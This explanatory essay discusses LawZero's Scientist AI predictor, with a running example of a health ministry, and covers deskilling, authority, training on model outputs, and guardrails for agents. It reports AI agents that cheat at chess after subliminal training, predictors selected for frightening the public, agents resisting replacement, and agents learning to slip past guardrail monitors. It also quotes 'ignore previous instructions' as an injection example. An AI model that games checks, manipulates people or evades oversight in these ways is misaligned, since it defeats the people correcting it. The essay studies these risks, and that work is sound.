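The Norwegian trial tested whether such a loss lasts. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

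| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. In Poland the odds fell by 31 per cent. Although the two studies used different measures, a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely among the Norwegians, but a smaller one is possible.

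Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the loss may disappear once people no longer expect help. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after doctors began using AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. However, doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

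People can also learn from an AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each then performed 1,000 colonoscopies unaided. Those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, against 30.3 per cent for the others, and spent about a minute longer on the inspection. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training taught the AI-trained group to look more carefully. The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so the difference may reflect talent they had from the start.

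If people can both learn from a predictor and lose skill by relying on it, the effect probably depends on the kind of help it gives. A box around a polyp shows a trainee what she missed while she is still looking at it. An official learns much less from a probability of 0.69 for plan A, and the winter's deaths give her only one noisy data point a year. She might learn more from the Explainer's intermediate statements, because she can compare them with her own reasons.

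The reassuring part of the Norwegian result may not carry over to the ministry either. An endoscopist who stops using AI still has her own eyes and years of practice. If the ministry has let its disease modellers go, it will not regain their expertise by switching off the predictor.

### The right to overrule

Even then, the minister could refuse to sign. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why that right may mean little. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision and depends on who has the information. A minister who knows less than her adviser can overrule the advice, but she would usually be replacing it with a guess.

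A simplified version of their model makes this precise. A principal must choose among projects, some of which would be disastrous. With probability E, she finds out which project is best for her, and gains B by choosing it. If she doesn't, she approves whatever her subordinate proposes. The subordinate has found something to propose with probability e, and it is also the best project for her with probability a. Her expected gain, before the cost of investigating, is

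B × [E + (1 − E) × e × a].

The benefit of investigating a little more is therefore proportional to 1 − ea, so she has less reason to find things out for herself when her adviser is better informed and more loyal. If the subordinate is informed half the time (e = 0.5) and shares her preference in 60 per cent of cases (a = 0.6), this is 0.7. If an adviser is informed 90 per cent of the time (e = 0.9) and always proposes what is best for her (a = 1), it is only 0.1.

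Aghion and Tirole argue that giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control. A human adviser whose proposals the minister keeps rejecting may stop preparing them. This problem disappears when the adviser is a predictor with no interests, because the minister can overrule it as often as she likes without making its next answer worse.

But the predictor's lack of interests does not make a equal to 1, because the ministry's table of plans reflects someone's choice of query, harm and sorting rule. If the programmer sorts by deaths prevented and the minister signs the top plan five years running, the minister has formal authority but the programmer has much of the real authority, perhaps without knowing it. Because the predictor is disinterested, the minister may assume the whole arrangement is disinterested too, and check less than she would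 with an adviser whose loyalties she doubted.

Overload and urgency also increase a subordinate's real authority. A minister with 40 decisions to sign during an epidemic has little time to look into any of them, so she will depend on the table most when a mistake in it would do the most harm.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how something similar could happen to a whole society, even if no AI seeks power. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. As AI takes over more labour and thinking, that need weakens. Competition puts any firm or state that limits its use of AI at a disadvantage.

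People could still vote and choose what to buy, but these controls might weaken too. A very wealthy firm can influence regulation and public opinion, and a government that depends less on its citizens has less reason to listen to them. Losses in one area could therefore speed up losses in another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the result could be permanent, because by the time people wanted their influence back, they would no longer be able to recover it.

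Only part of this argument applies to a predictor, because it can replace people's judgment but not physical work such as driving an ambulance. That part still matters. Suppose the ministry used to call village doctors every autumn because it needed their estimates, and the doctors also used the calls to complain about closed clinics and bad roads. Once the predictor can forecast from hospital records, the ministry stops calling. The villagers still have the right to complain, but the ministry no longer has a practical reason to hear them.

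One reply is that people who keep formal authority can take back control whenever they notice a problem. This reply is strong when the change is easy to see and reverse, as when a hospital switches off an AI that marks polyps. It is weaker when people have lost the knowledge they need to notice the problem, or when each person has good reason to keep accepting the advice.

Trustworthy predictions could help people protect their influence, provided they have access to the predictor and think to ask. Citizens could ask how likely their district is to lose its hospital within ten years under each party's policy, and those who now learn of such plans too late could organise in time. But foresight does not remove competition. Ten countries might all foresee that replacing officials with AI will weaken their voters, and each might still go ahead for fear of falling behind the others.

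Institutions can serve people whose labour they don't need. Retired people, for example, do little paid work but have considerable political power in many democracies. It is less clear whether institutions would still serve such people if most voters did little paid work, since pensioners today share interests with working relatives and with workers who expect to retire.

The experiments cannot settle this dispute. They show that individuals often use good advice badly and may lose some skill while they rely on it, but nobody has measured the social feedback that Kulveit and colleagues predict. The danger seems real but limited if the predictor only informs officials, and it grows if the ministry connects the predictor to agents that also do the work.

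### What users can do

A common proposal is that people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. In one of three designs, Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists assess each patient first without AI and then with it. They found no evidence that the order of the assessments affected diagnostic quality, so recording a judgment first probably doesn't prevent the errors people make when they combine it with the AI's.

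It does allow a better method of combining the two estimates. The researchers used a statistical formula to combine the radiologists' unaided probabilities with the AI's, which gave an AUC of 0.88, against 0.85 for the AI alone. The ministry could do something similar by including "the staff's estimate is 60 per cent" in a query's context, where the predictor would treat it as a report of what the staff believe. The staff would have to make the estimate before seeing the predictor's answer. Otherwise, the predictor would treat its own evidence as theirs. A dated series of such estimates would also show whether the staff were getting worse.

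Another remedy is to divide the work. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that for most patients it was best for either the radiologist or the AI to make the diagnosis alone, and seldom best for the radiologist to make it with the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. The ministry could show staff the predictor's forecast only when it is close to 0 or 1. But that would hide the uncertain forecasts that yes-or-no decisions often depend on, and a confident forecast can still be wrong when the stakes are high.

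Explanations have a mixed record. In the 2024 analysis, they made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but it reported no such benefit when people working with the AI were compared with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

Hospitals and ministries might also decide some cases without AI to keep people in practice. This may not be enough, because the doctors in the Polish study did almost half of their later examinations without AI and still found fewer adenomas. Perhaps practice helps only if people find out what they missed. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials in which doctors alternate between working with and without AI, and for research on "cognitive forcing techniques", which make people think before they accept a suggestion.

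Practising without the predictor can also harm the people affected by the decision. In the earlier example of plans A and B, the ministry could expect to save 810 lives with the forecast and 700 without it, so one winter of unaided planning would save 110 fewer lives on average. The officials can avoid this loss if they write their own forecast and choose a plan before they open the predictor's answer, and then act on whichever method has the better record. In April they can compare both forecasts with the actual number of deaths. This takes staff time every year, and a ministry that trusts its predictor will be tempted to skip it.

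## What is passed on when later systems are trained on a predictor's outputs?

If the officials write down their own forecast every autumn and compare it with the deaths in April, they also create data. LawZero will eventually want to train a new predictor, and by then the world will contain the old one's answers, the decisions people based on them and the results. Other developers may also use the old predictor to produce training data for different systems. Its outputs could therefore influence later systems even though it had no goal of producing a successor.

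### How an answer becomes training data

A predictor's answer can influence later training data through its effects on the world. Suppose the ministry publishes a forecast of a severe winter, more people get vaccinated, and few people die. Bengio and colleagues allow that outcome into a later training dataset. Although the record is true, the new predictor could wrongly learn from it that winters that begin like this one are harmless.

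Their formal language can express the missing cause because it contains statements that give, digit by digit, a predictor's answer to each query after training on a particular dataset. The new predictor can therefore include the old forecast among the reasons few people died, provided that someone logged what the ministry released and when.

A predictor's answers also influence what people measure. Suppose the ministry can test only 100 of its 1,000 batches of vaccine, and it tests those the predictor rates riskiest. If the predictor misses one kind of fault, batches with that fault go untested, and the next dataset will contain no examples of it either. Bengio and colleagues treat the selection of records as causally exogenous, which means nothing else in their model causes it. This assumption seems a poor fit once earlier answers have influenced which batches are tested. The ministry could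 reduce the problem by testing some batches at random.

People can also turn answers into training data on purpose. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues mention distilling a narrow AI, one limited to a single task, from a generalist model. The ministry might ask the predictor a million questions about clinic timetables and train a small scheduling program on the answers.

The same proposal uses synthetic data inside the Scientist AI. A world model generates theories to explain observations, and simulations based on those theories help train the network that answers questions. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large network. A program with the rules built in can generate any number of practice games. Simulated epidemics could likewise cover emergencies that are rare in hospital records.

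However, the simulations contain no new evidence about the world. Their results follow from the theories, including any mistakes in them. Bengio and colleagues warn that an overconfident world model can lead a system to "false treasures" that exist only in the model.

### One witness counted three times

Suppose the officials begin with even odds of a severe winter. They receive a report of early hospital admissions, which is four times as likely before a severe winter as before a mild one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio, giving 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent. The predictor, given the same report, also outputs 80 per cent.

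Someone saves that answer, and the next dataset contains both the report and the answer. If the new predictor treats the answer as a fresh witness, as reliable as the report, it multiplies the odds by 4 again:

| What the predictor counts | Odds of a severe winter | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital report | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The report and one saved answer | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| The report and two saved answers | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |

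The epidemiologist who counted the same admissions twice made this mistake once, but a series of predictors could repeat it in every generation. They could become almost certain of something that nobody had checked again, even though there is still only one hospital report.

The mistake comes from treating an answer as evidence. Copying the answer doesn't cause it, because a scheduling program that learns to reproduce the predictor's 80 per cent will also give 80 per cent.

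### What a source label does

LawZero protects against this through contextualization, which means rewriting data to distinguish "X is true" from "someone said X". Software marks most material as communication acts, which are records of who said something, with the place of publication and the date. It does this by default unless a record is clearly a measurement, the output of a computation or a proof.

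Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the purpose of contextualizing data by imagining an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model would learn to repeat it, and each new copy would make the problem harder to fix. A predictor trained on contextualized data mainly learns from each copy about the people who write such things.

A saved answer should go into the dataset in the same way, as a report that a particular predictor, trained on particular data, answered 0.8 to a particular query. If the label is right and the new predictor already has the old one's data, the answer adds nothing:

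P(severe | data, "the predictor answered 0.8 from these data") = P(severe | data).

This holds because the old predictor would have given the same answer from those data whether the coming winter was severe or mild. The answer's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

A labelled answer can legitimately add information when the query contained facts that the new dataset lacks. Suppose a doctor mentioned in her query that her wards were already full, and the predictor answered 90 per cent, or odds of 9:1. If no other record of the full wards survives, the new predictor should raise its odds from 4:1 to 9:1. But if the doctor was only asking what would happen if her wards filled up, her query is no evidence that they did. A good label would have to record whether she was reporting that her wards were full or asking about a hypothetical.

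An answer may also save the new predictor some computation. A network with limited computing power may not have worked out everything its data imply, so it could learn from the answer of a predictor that spent longer on the question.

LawZero has stated what contextualization must achieve but has not published a finished method. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional mislabelled records and concede that someone might attack the labelling software.

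A correct label also doesn't help if it doesn't change what the network learns. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports experiments in which ordinary language models learned from invented documents that opened with a warning. One version said that someone had inserted the document to make models believe something false. The warnings reduced the models' belief in outrageous claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones. When asked directly, the models could tell that the documents were false, yet training on them still changed what the models believed.

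LawZero's predictor would have an advantage over those models because its training makes it assign a probability to the claim separately from the report. That may be enough to make the label effective. But a saved forecast of 80 per cent is the kind of plausible claim for which the warnings failed, so LawZero would need to test the label on a working system.

### When people repeat the answer without its source

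Even perfect labels record only who said something, not where that person got it. Suppose the ministry publishes its 80 per cent forecast, and ten doctors then write to a newspaper saying they expect a severe winter. The dataset correctly attributes each letter to its author, but none of the letters mentions the forecast.

A doctor who judged independently would write such a letter with probability 0.8 before a severe winter and 0.2 before a mild one. Ten independent letters would multiply the odds of a severe winter by 4^10, or about a million. If all ten doctors were repeating the ministry's forecast, they would have written the same letters before either kind of winter, so the odds should not change.

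Suppose the new predictor thinks it equally likely that all ten doctors copied the forecast and that none did. The probability of ten such letters is then

- before a severe winter: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8^10 = 0.554
- before a mild winter: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2^10 = 0.500.

The odds rise by a factor of only 1.11, which takes the probability from 80 to 82 per cent. Perfect agreement is more likely if the doctors copied, so the letters are weak evidence about the winter.

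A predictor that treated each doctor separately, with a 50 per cent chance of copying each time, would multiply the odds by 1.5 for every letter and reach 99.6 per cent. It would have the same letters and labels, but would fail to account for the possibility that one published forecast influenced all ten doctors.

The Scientist AI is supposed to learn causal models, so it could in principle represent the forecast as a common source, but it would need evidence that the doctors had seen the forecast. A dated log of released answers would also help, because the new predictor could use it to determine that all ten letters appeared in the week after the forecast.

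A causal model would not help much if the label marking a figure as a prediction were lost completely. A clerk might copy "chance of a severe winter: 80 per cent" into a table of hospital statistics, where the software could process it as a measurement. The new predictor would then be trained on an old prediction as if it were an observed fact.

### Copies of copies

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) describes a more drastic kind of inheritance in language models. Shumailov and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The models got steadily worse. Given a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original articles in every generation's training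 data, the damage was much smaller.

Rare events tend to disappear first when each predictor is trained on the outputs of the one before. Suppose one winter in 100 brings a new strain of influenza. A predictor simulates 100 winters, and each later predictor is trained only on its predecessor's simulations, then simulates 100 winters of its own. There is a 37 per cent chance that the first set of simulations contains no new strain (0.99^100 = 0.37), in which case no later predictor can learn that one is possible. If the chain continues for long enough, there is a 99 per cent chance that new strains disappear from the simulations and a 1 per cent chance that every simulated winter has one.

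Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't usually throw the old data away. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it, and found that collapse did not occur when the original data stayed in. The reason is easiest to see when each generation estimates a single number, such as the average length of the flu season. Let e₁ be the first generation's error and e₂, e₃ and so on the fresh errors that later generations introduce. After n generations, the total error is

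- if each generation replaces the data: e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + … + eₙ
- if each generation adds to the data: e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n.

If the new errors in each generation are independent and equally large on average, the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations, n, when each generation's outputs replace the earlier data. If the outputs are added to the earlier data instead, the expected squared error stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times that of the first generation, however many generations follow.

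LawZero's plans match the safe case in this comparison, because Bengio and colleagues require each later dataset to contain all of the earlier one. Their world model also learns from observations, so it need not learn from its own simulations.

But keeping the original data does not prevent one source from being counted several times. The hospital report stayed in the dataset throughout that example, and the same is true of the flu season. After 100 generations that add to the data, a naive statistician would have 100 times as many records and claim a margin of error one-tenth as wide, although the true error would be slightly larger than at the start. Model collapse is therefore probably a smaller danger for a new predictor than false confidence. Only correct labels and a good account of copying can prevent false confidence.

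### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A system can inherit a flaw that is not visible in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made one language model, the teacher, favour owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and trained another model, the student, on them. The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. This worked when both models came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, training a student on the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher if the student starts with the teacher's original weights.

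The ministry would worry that a predictor that underestimates heart damage could pass this tendency on to later systems trained on its forecasts of delivery times. An auditor might not prevent this by removing every mention of hearts from the training data.

Later researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation, a training method that keeps a model's weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead. It also depended heavily on the setting. One student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent without them.

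Calling subliminal learning an "artifact" now looks too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect in a small model while retraining all its weights. They also found a usually much weaker effect between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19 per cent exceeded the comparison group, and their median gain was 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) also finds stronger transfer with low-rank adaptation than with full retraining, and weak transfer between different base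 models.

To explain the weaker transfer, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a direction in its internal activity that has roughly the same effect as the teacher's instruction to love owls. Part of that direction is specific to one model, so it has less effect in another.

Models can pass on skills and a tendency to cheat in this way, as well as preferences for animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27 to 60 per cent. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess and trained students only on numbers it had generated. The students tried to cheat in 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for the model before this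 training.

Transfer was often stronger when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of just the words the teacher chose. In the hardest task, predicting the outputs of a small random network, the student learned nothing useful beyond the answer format until Dubiński and colleagues gave it the probabilities. This is relevant to LawZero because its predictor outputs only probabilities, although one probability per query reveals less than a probability for every possible next word.

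How far these results apply depends on which system people are training. The ministry's scheduling program is most at risk, especially if its developers start from a copy of the predictor's network, because they would then be training it to imitate a teacher with the same weights. They could reduce the risk by starting from an unrelated network.

A new Scientist AI would be less exposed to this risk. LawZero intends to start it from random weights and train it towards the posterior, so it would learn to explain the old predictor's answers rather than imitate them. Some risk might remain, because the network would still be learning from those answers when it learned to predict them. LawZero's short-term plan, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is to build an early guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model. Such a guardrail could share a base model with the agents it checks.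 If its developers also trained it on text from those agents, it might pick up some of the agents' traits.

### Choosing the predictors that worked out well

A predictor could also acquire something like a goal through the choices people make between training runs. Consequence-invariance prevents a training run from rewarding a predictor for its effects on the world, but it doesn't apply to decisions made outside training, such as a ministry's decision to keep a predictor for another year.

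Suppose one predictor in 100 tends to exaggerate bad news. Its forecasts frighten people into getting vaccinated, so fewer of them die. Ministries judge predictors by how many people die that winter, and they keep 90 per cent of the exaggerators but only 60 per cent of the rest. If developers build each new generation by copying the predictors that ministries keep, the odds that a predictor exaggerates rise by half each generation. After ten generations, 37 per cent of predictors exaggerate, and after 20, 97 per cent do.

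Even if every training run followed the rules, people could have bred predictors that frighten the public because frightening the public worked. Some officials might welcome that, but the same process could just as easily favour predictors that flatter ministers or make the world easier to forecast.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this kind of selection in a simple experiment. A learner repeatedly predicts two numbers that vary at random around 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts 0 for both has an average squared error of 2 per round. A learner that always predicts just above 0.5 for the first number has an error of about 1.25 on that number and none on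 the other, so its total error is lower even though its prediction for the first number is less accurate.

Ordinary training almost never led learners to use this trick, because each update considered only the current round. The researchers then added an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst 20 per cent of learners with copies of the best 20 per cent. The training within each learner and the measure of success stayed the same, but learners in large populations now often used the trick. In a simulated news service, the same outer loop made recommendations more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further.

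The comparison with the ministry is imperfect. Krueger and colleagues found that the trick appeared more often with larger populations and more frequent selection, but ministries would choose among a handful of predictors perhaps once a year. Krueger and colleagues' outer loop also copied the winners' weights. If LawZero starts every predictor from fresh random weights, the exaggerators pass on no weights, so their share need not grow from one generation to the next. This limits the effect of selection. If each independent run has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous predictor, then choosing among 20 of them by any rule gives at most a 20-in-a-million chance of picking a dangerous one.

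A new predictor can inherit more than its predecessor's weights. Developers would probably reuse the prior, the labelling software and the training settings of a predictor that people liked. If one of those had caused the old predictor to exaggerate, every new predictor could exaggerate too, even with fresh weights. Training on the old predictor's answers could also pass on its habits, and developers would be tempted to reuse the old weights to save money on training.

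LawZero's rules address only part of this. The introduction to the 2026 safety case excludes any feedback loop in which "deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors", which seems to cover choices made between generations. The formal requirements are narrower and apply to the objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions within a training process. The safety theorem also concerns such a process. The mathematics does not cover a ministry cancelling a contract or an engineer remembering which design caused trouble.

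Another rule requires developers to choose among saved versions using only measurements on the fixed dataset. Across generations, this rule can still let a predictor's effects on the world influence which design is kept. Last winter's deaths were an outcome when they happened, but they become fixed data once LawZero adds them to the next dataset. If LawZero then uses that dataset to decide which old predictor's design to keep, a predictor whose published forecasts made the winter easier to predict would score well, partly because it had helped to cause the events in the dataset.

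LawZero could avoid this by scoring each predictor only on records that its own answers could not have affected, such as records from before its release or from countries that never used it. Krueger and colleagues tried a related remedy, moving learners between copies of the environment so that none benefited from changes it had made. This nearly eliminated the problem in their simple tests but did not work well in the simulated news service.

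The ministry still needs a way to drop a bad predictor, because keeping one that had done harm would be irresponsible. Dropping it does little to select for manipulation unless developers also use the remaining predictors as templates. To compare predictors that might become templates, the ministry could collect forecasts from each and seal them until April. Nobody would act on a sealed forecast, so a predictor could score well only by being accurate. But the ministry would learn least from these tests about public warnings, because a warning has to be published to do any good.

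## Can a predictor help people build an agent they can trust?

After a few winters with a reliable predictor, the ministry may still want the agent it considered at the start, because the predictor cannot buy doses or send out vans. The ministry would then have a successor, which people would build with the predictor's help.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed three uses for the Scientist AI. It could speed up human science, guard against unsafe agents, and help researchers build smarter AI, even superintelligent AI, more safely than they could by relying on agents. For the third use, developers might ask the predictor for advice on a design, use its probabilities as the reward in training, or have it check a finished agent's actions.

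| Role of the predictor | What people must trust | What values they must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser on design | Its forecasts about systems that nobody has built yet | Which failures to ask about, and how much risk of each to accept |
| Source of reward | Its probabilities for any behaviour that training may discover | Everything the agent should care about, because it will learn to pursue whatever scores well |
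| Guardrail | Its estimates of harm for actions that a capable agent has chosen | The harms, the thresholds and the fallback |

### Rewarding an agent with the predictor's scores

Suppose the campaign agent proposes actions, and its developers ask the predictor how likely each one is to save lives, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the agent towards higher scores. This doesn't necessarily break LawZero's rules for training the predictor, because the predictor's weights stay fixed. But it selects the agent for the predicted consequences of its actions, which gives the agent a goal that the predictor lacks.

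The agent will also learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model is a network trained to score answers as a human judge would. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of the human judge and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. They then optimised a language model to score well on one of the smaller reward models. Both reward models' scores rose at first, but with more optimisation the smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's score fell.

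The researchers described how far the language model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the gain according to the large model followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α reflects the early benefit of optimising, and β reflects how quickly errors reduce it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values), keeping the best of 6 answers gains 0.74, the best of 150 gains 1, and the best of 22,000 gains only 0.75. For reinforcement learning, the curve was R(d) = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models did better, so a more accurate predictor should let developers optimise further before the agent gets worse. But the developers would see only the predictor's score, which keeps rising even after the agent starts getting worse.

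Companies still train AI systems on learned rewards. Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that the judges in alignment training are human raters, or AI systems that predict what those raters would score highly. Replacing these judges with a predictor that estimates whether an answer is true would remove the incentive to flatter the raters.

Bengio also describes a problem that would remain even if the reward were perfectly accurate. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so an agent rewarded for reducing influenza deaths has a reason to avoid being replaced. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he once showed reinforcement-learning researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil," and he wants to build agents without it.

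### Checking an agent that already exists

LawZero plans to start with the guardrail, and Be Giant names Claude and Gemini among the systems whose actions the guardrail could check. People would specify the harms and thresholds, as they do when the guardrail checks forecasts.

The fallback needs more thought for an agent than for a forecast. If the guardrail stops the campaign agent halfway through a delivery, thousands of doses may spoil in a warm depot. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2026 safety case that an agent needs a conservative default action to take when its proposal looks too risky. Someone at the ministry has to write that default for each kind of job and decide how much a spoiled delivery matters.

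In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Harbin Institute of Technology tested guardrails that work by prediction. They compared agents that received no forecasts, agents that could use forecasts as advice, and agents whose actions a forecast could block. The table gives their results for computer-based office tasks, with scores out of 100.

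| Model behind the agent | Safety, no forecasts | Safety, forecasts can block | Task completion, no forecasts | Task completion, forecasts can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking made all four agents safer here, but three completed less of their work, and the agents processed about six times as much text. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20 to 33 per cent for Gemini but fell for the other three. Using forecasts only as advice lowered two agents' safety scores on the office tasks.

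Part of the problem was that a model's forecasts could have good overall accuracy and still miss many dangerous actions. If 5 of 100 actions are dangerous, a forecaster that labels every action safe is right 95 per cent of the time. The forecasts were also less accurate for actions further ahead, and an agent may do its most serious harm many steps later.

Some of the safety gain remained even when the researchers corrupted the forecasts, perhaps because the interruption itself made the agents reconsider. Agents that received forecasts verified as correct for the next action still broke safety rules later. The forecasters were general-purpose language models, often the same model as the agent, so these results are more relevant to using a predictor as a guardrail than to LawZero's design. Training a model for the job may help. *JANUS* (2026) describes a guardrail trained on simulated runs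 to anticipate delayed risks. It reduced the success of attacks on four benchmarks without making the agents much less useful.

LawZero's design might also protect an agent that reads text from strangers. If a web page contains "ignore previous instructions", the predictor receives it as a record of what someone wrote, not as an instruction. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection but have not yet shown it in a working system. *AI Safety* treats the predictor as one component among several and calls for independent verification and operational controls. The ministry's operational controls might include a spending limit that the agent cannot change.

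A capable enough agent may still get past the guardrail. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent trained to anticipate a guardrail's refusals could find actions that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe, much as people find wordings that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. He called a completely adversarial contest "hopeless", because no neural network is free of errors. LawZero's first product will face a milder version of that contest, since other companies train the agents it will check. Those companies could keep the contest mild by never training an agent on the guardrail's refusals.

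### Turning the predictor into an agent

In the longer term, Bengio wants to build the agent from the predictor itself. He claims the mathematics behind the predictor's safety can be extended to a capable agent. From what he told Wiblin, the construction has four parts.

First, the system asks the predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. In the notation of the safety case, it looks for an action a that gives a high value of

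Q(goal achieved and no harm | context, do(a)).

An agent that relies on this query alone can choose recklessly. Suppose a fast delivery has a 95 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 10 per cent chance of harming someone, while a slower one has an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 0.1 per cent chance of harm. If punctuality and harm are independent, the chance of arriving on time without harming anyone is 85.5 per cent for the fast delivery and 79.9 per cent for the slow one. The agent would choose the fast delivery, even though it is a hundred times as likely to hurt someone. A separate guardrail that blocked any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm would prevent this.

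Second, one neural network serves as both the policy, which gives probabilities for actions, and the guardrail, which gives probabilities of harm. Because the developers train both together, they can avoid optimising the policy too hard where the guardrail is unreliable.

Third, the network estimates how reliable its own answers are, so the system can reject an action when the estimate of harm is too uncertain. Bengio said this improves the odds but that the guarantee does not formally depend on it.

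Fourth, the network learns to act from records of what happened when people or other agents did various things, so it doesn't need to learn by trial and error in the world. Bengio compared this to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system plans with a learned model of its surroundings.

Bengio promises a guarantee that the agent would have an exponentially small chance of achieving any goal that is both harmful and challenging. He calls a goal challenging if a network with random weights could achieve it only by extraordinary luck. Training starts from such a network and penalises departures from the Bayesian answer, so he thinks it always pushes the network away from bad behaviour.

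This described work in progress. The safety case that LawZero published a few months later leaves out agentic scaffolds, so its theorem does not yet support the claim about agents.

### Would the guarantee carry over?

The safety case relies on dangerous predictors being rare because serious harm requires many coordinated errors or very large ones. That is plausible for a predictor that never plans, but a capable agent coordinates long sequences of actions as part of its job, so a harmful plan may need only one wrong approval from the guardrail. Suppose the campaign agent spends months negotiating with vaccine suppliers, and every step is harmless until it signs a contract that leaves the country dependent on a single factory. The harm occurs if the guardrail wrongly approves that one signature. A random network could never have conducted the negotiations, but the agent's developers trained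 it to do such work. Bengio would have to show that training for useful goals does not also make such harms easier to cause.

Training the policy and the guardrail together removes the adversary, but it also removes an independent check. If the network wrongly predicts that a vaccine is safe for the heart, the policy will propose the vaccine and the guardrail will approve it, because both rely on the same mistaken prediction. Wiblin remarked that a monitor built very differently from the agent could be valuable even if it were less intelligent. The ministry might therefore also want a separately trained guardrail with access to different data.

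In 2025, Bengio and colleagues themselves warned that asking for plans could bring back the dangers of agents. Picking plans with a high probability of success might work much like maximising a reward, and if a goal is hard to achieve safely, the search could find loopholes in the safety rules. They also described a mathematical problem. Suppose staff ask which purchases the ministry would make, given that nobody dies of influenza this winter. If the predictor gives that condition a probability of zero, the answer is undefined, so training cannot count any purchase as a mistake and a hidden goal could influence the choice. Staff who set the agent impossibly ambitious goals would therefore weaken one of its protections.

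Wiblin's other objections were mostly about whether such an agent would be good enough for anyone to use:

- A guardrail trained with much less computing power could be outwitted. Bengio replied that checking for harm is a narrower job and needs less, but conceded that the full agent would need about as much as the leading models.
- Models that knew a great deal once struggled to navigate a web page, so a good predictor might be a clumsy agent. Bengio's reply was that the training data can include records of agents doing such tasks.
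- Learning from verified facts in mathematics and science might not carry over to psychology or politics. Bengio expected the system to become unsure in that case, rather than confidently wrong.

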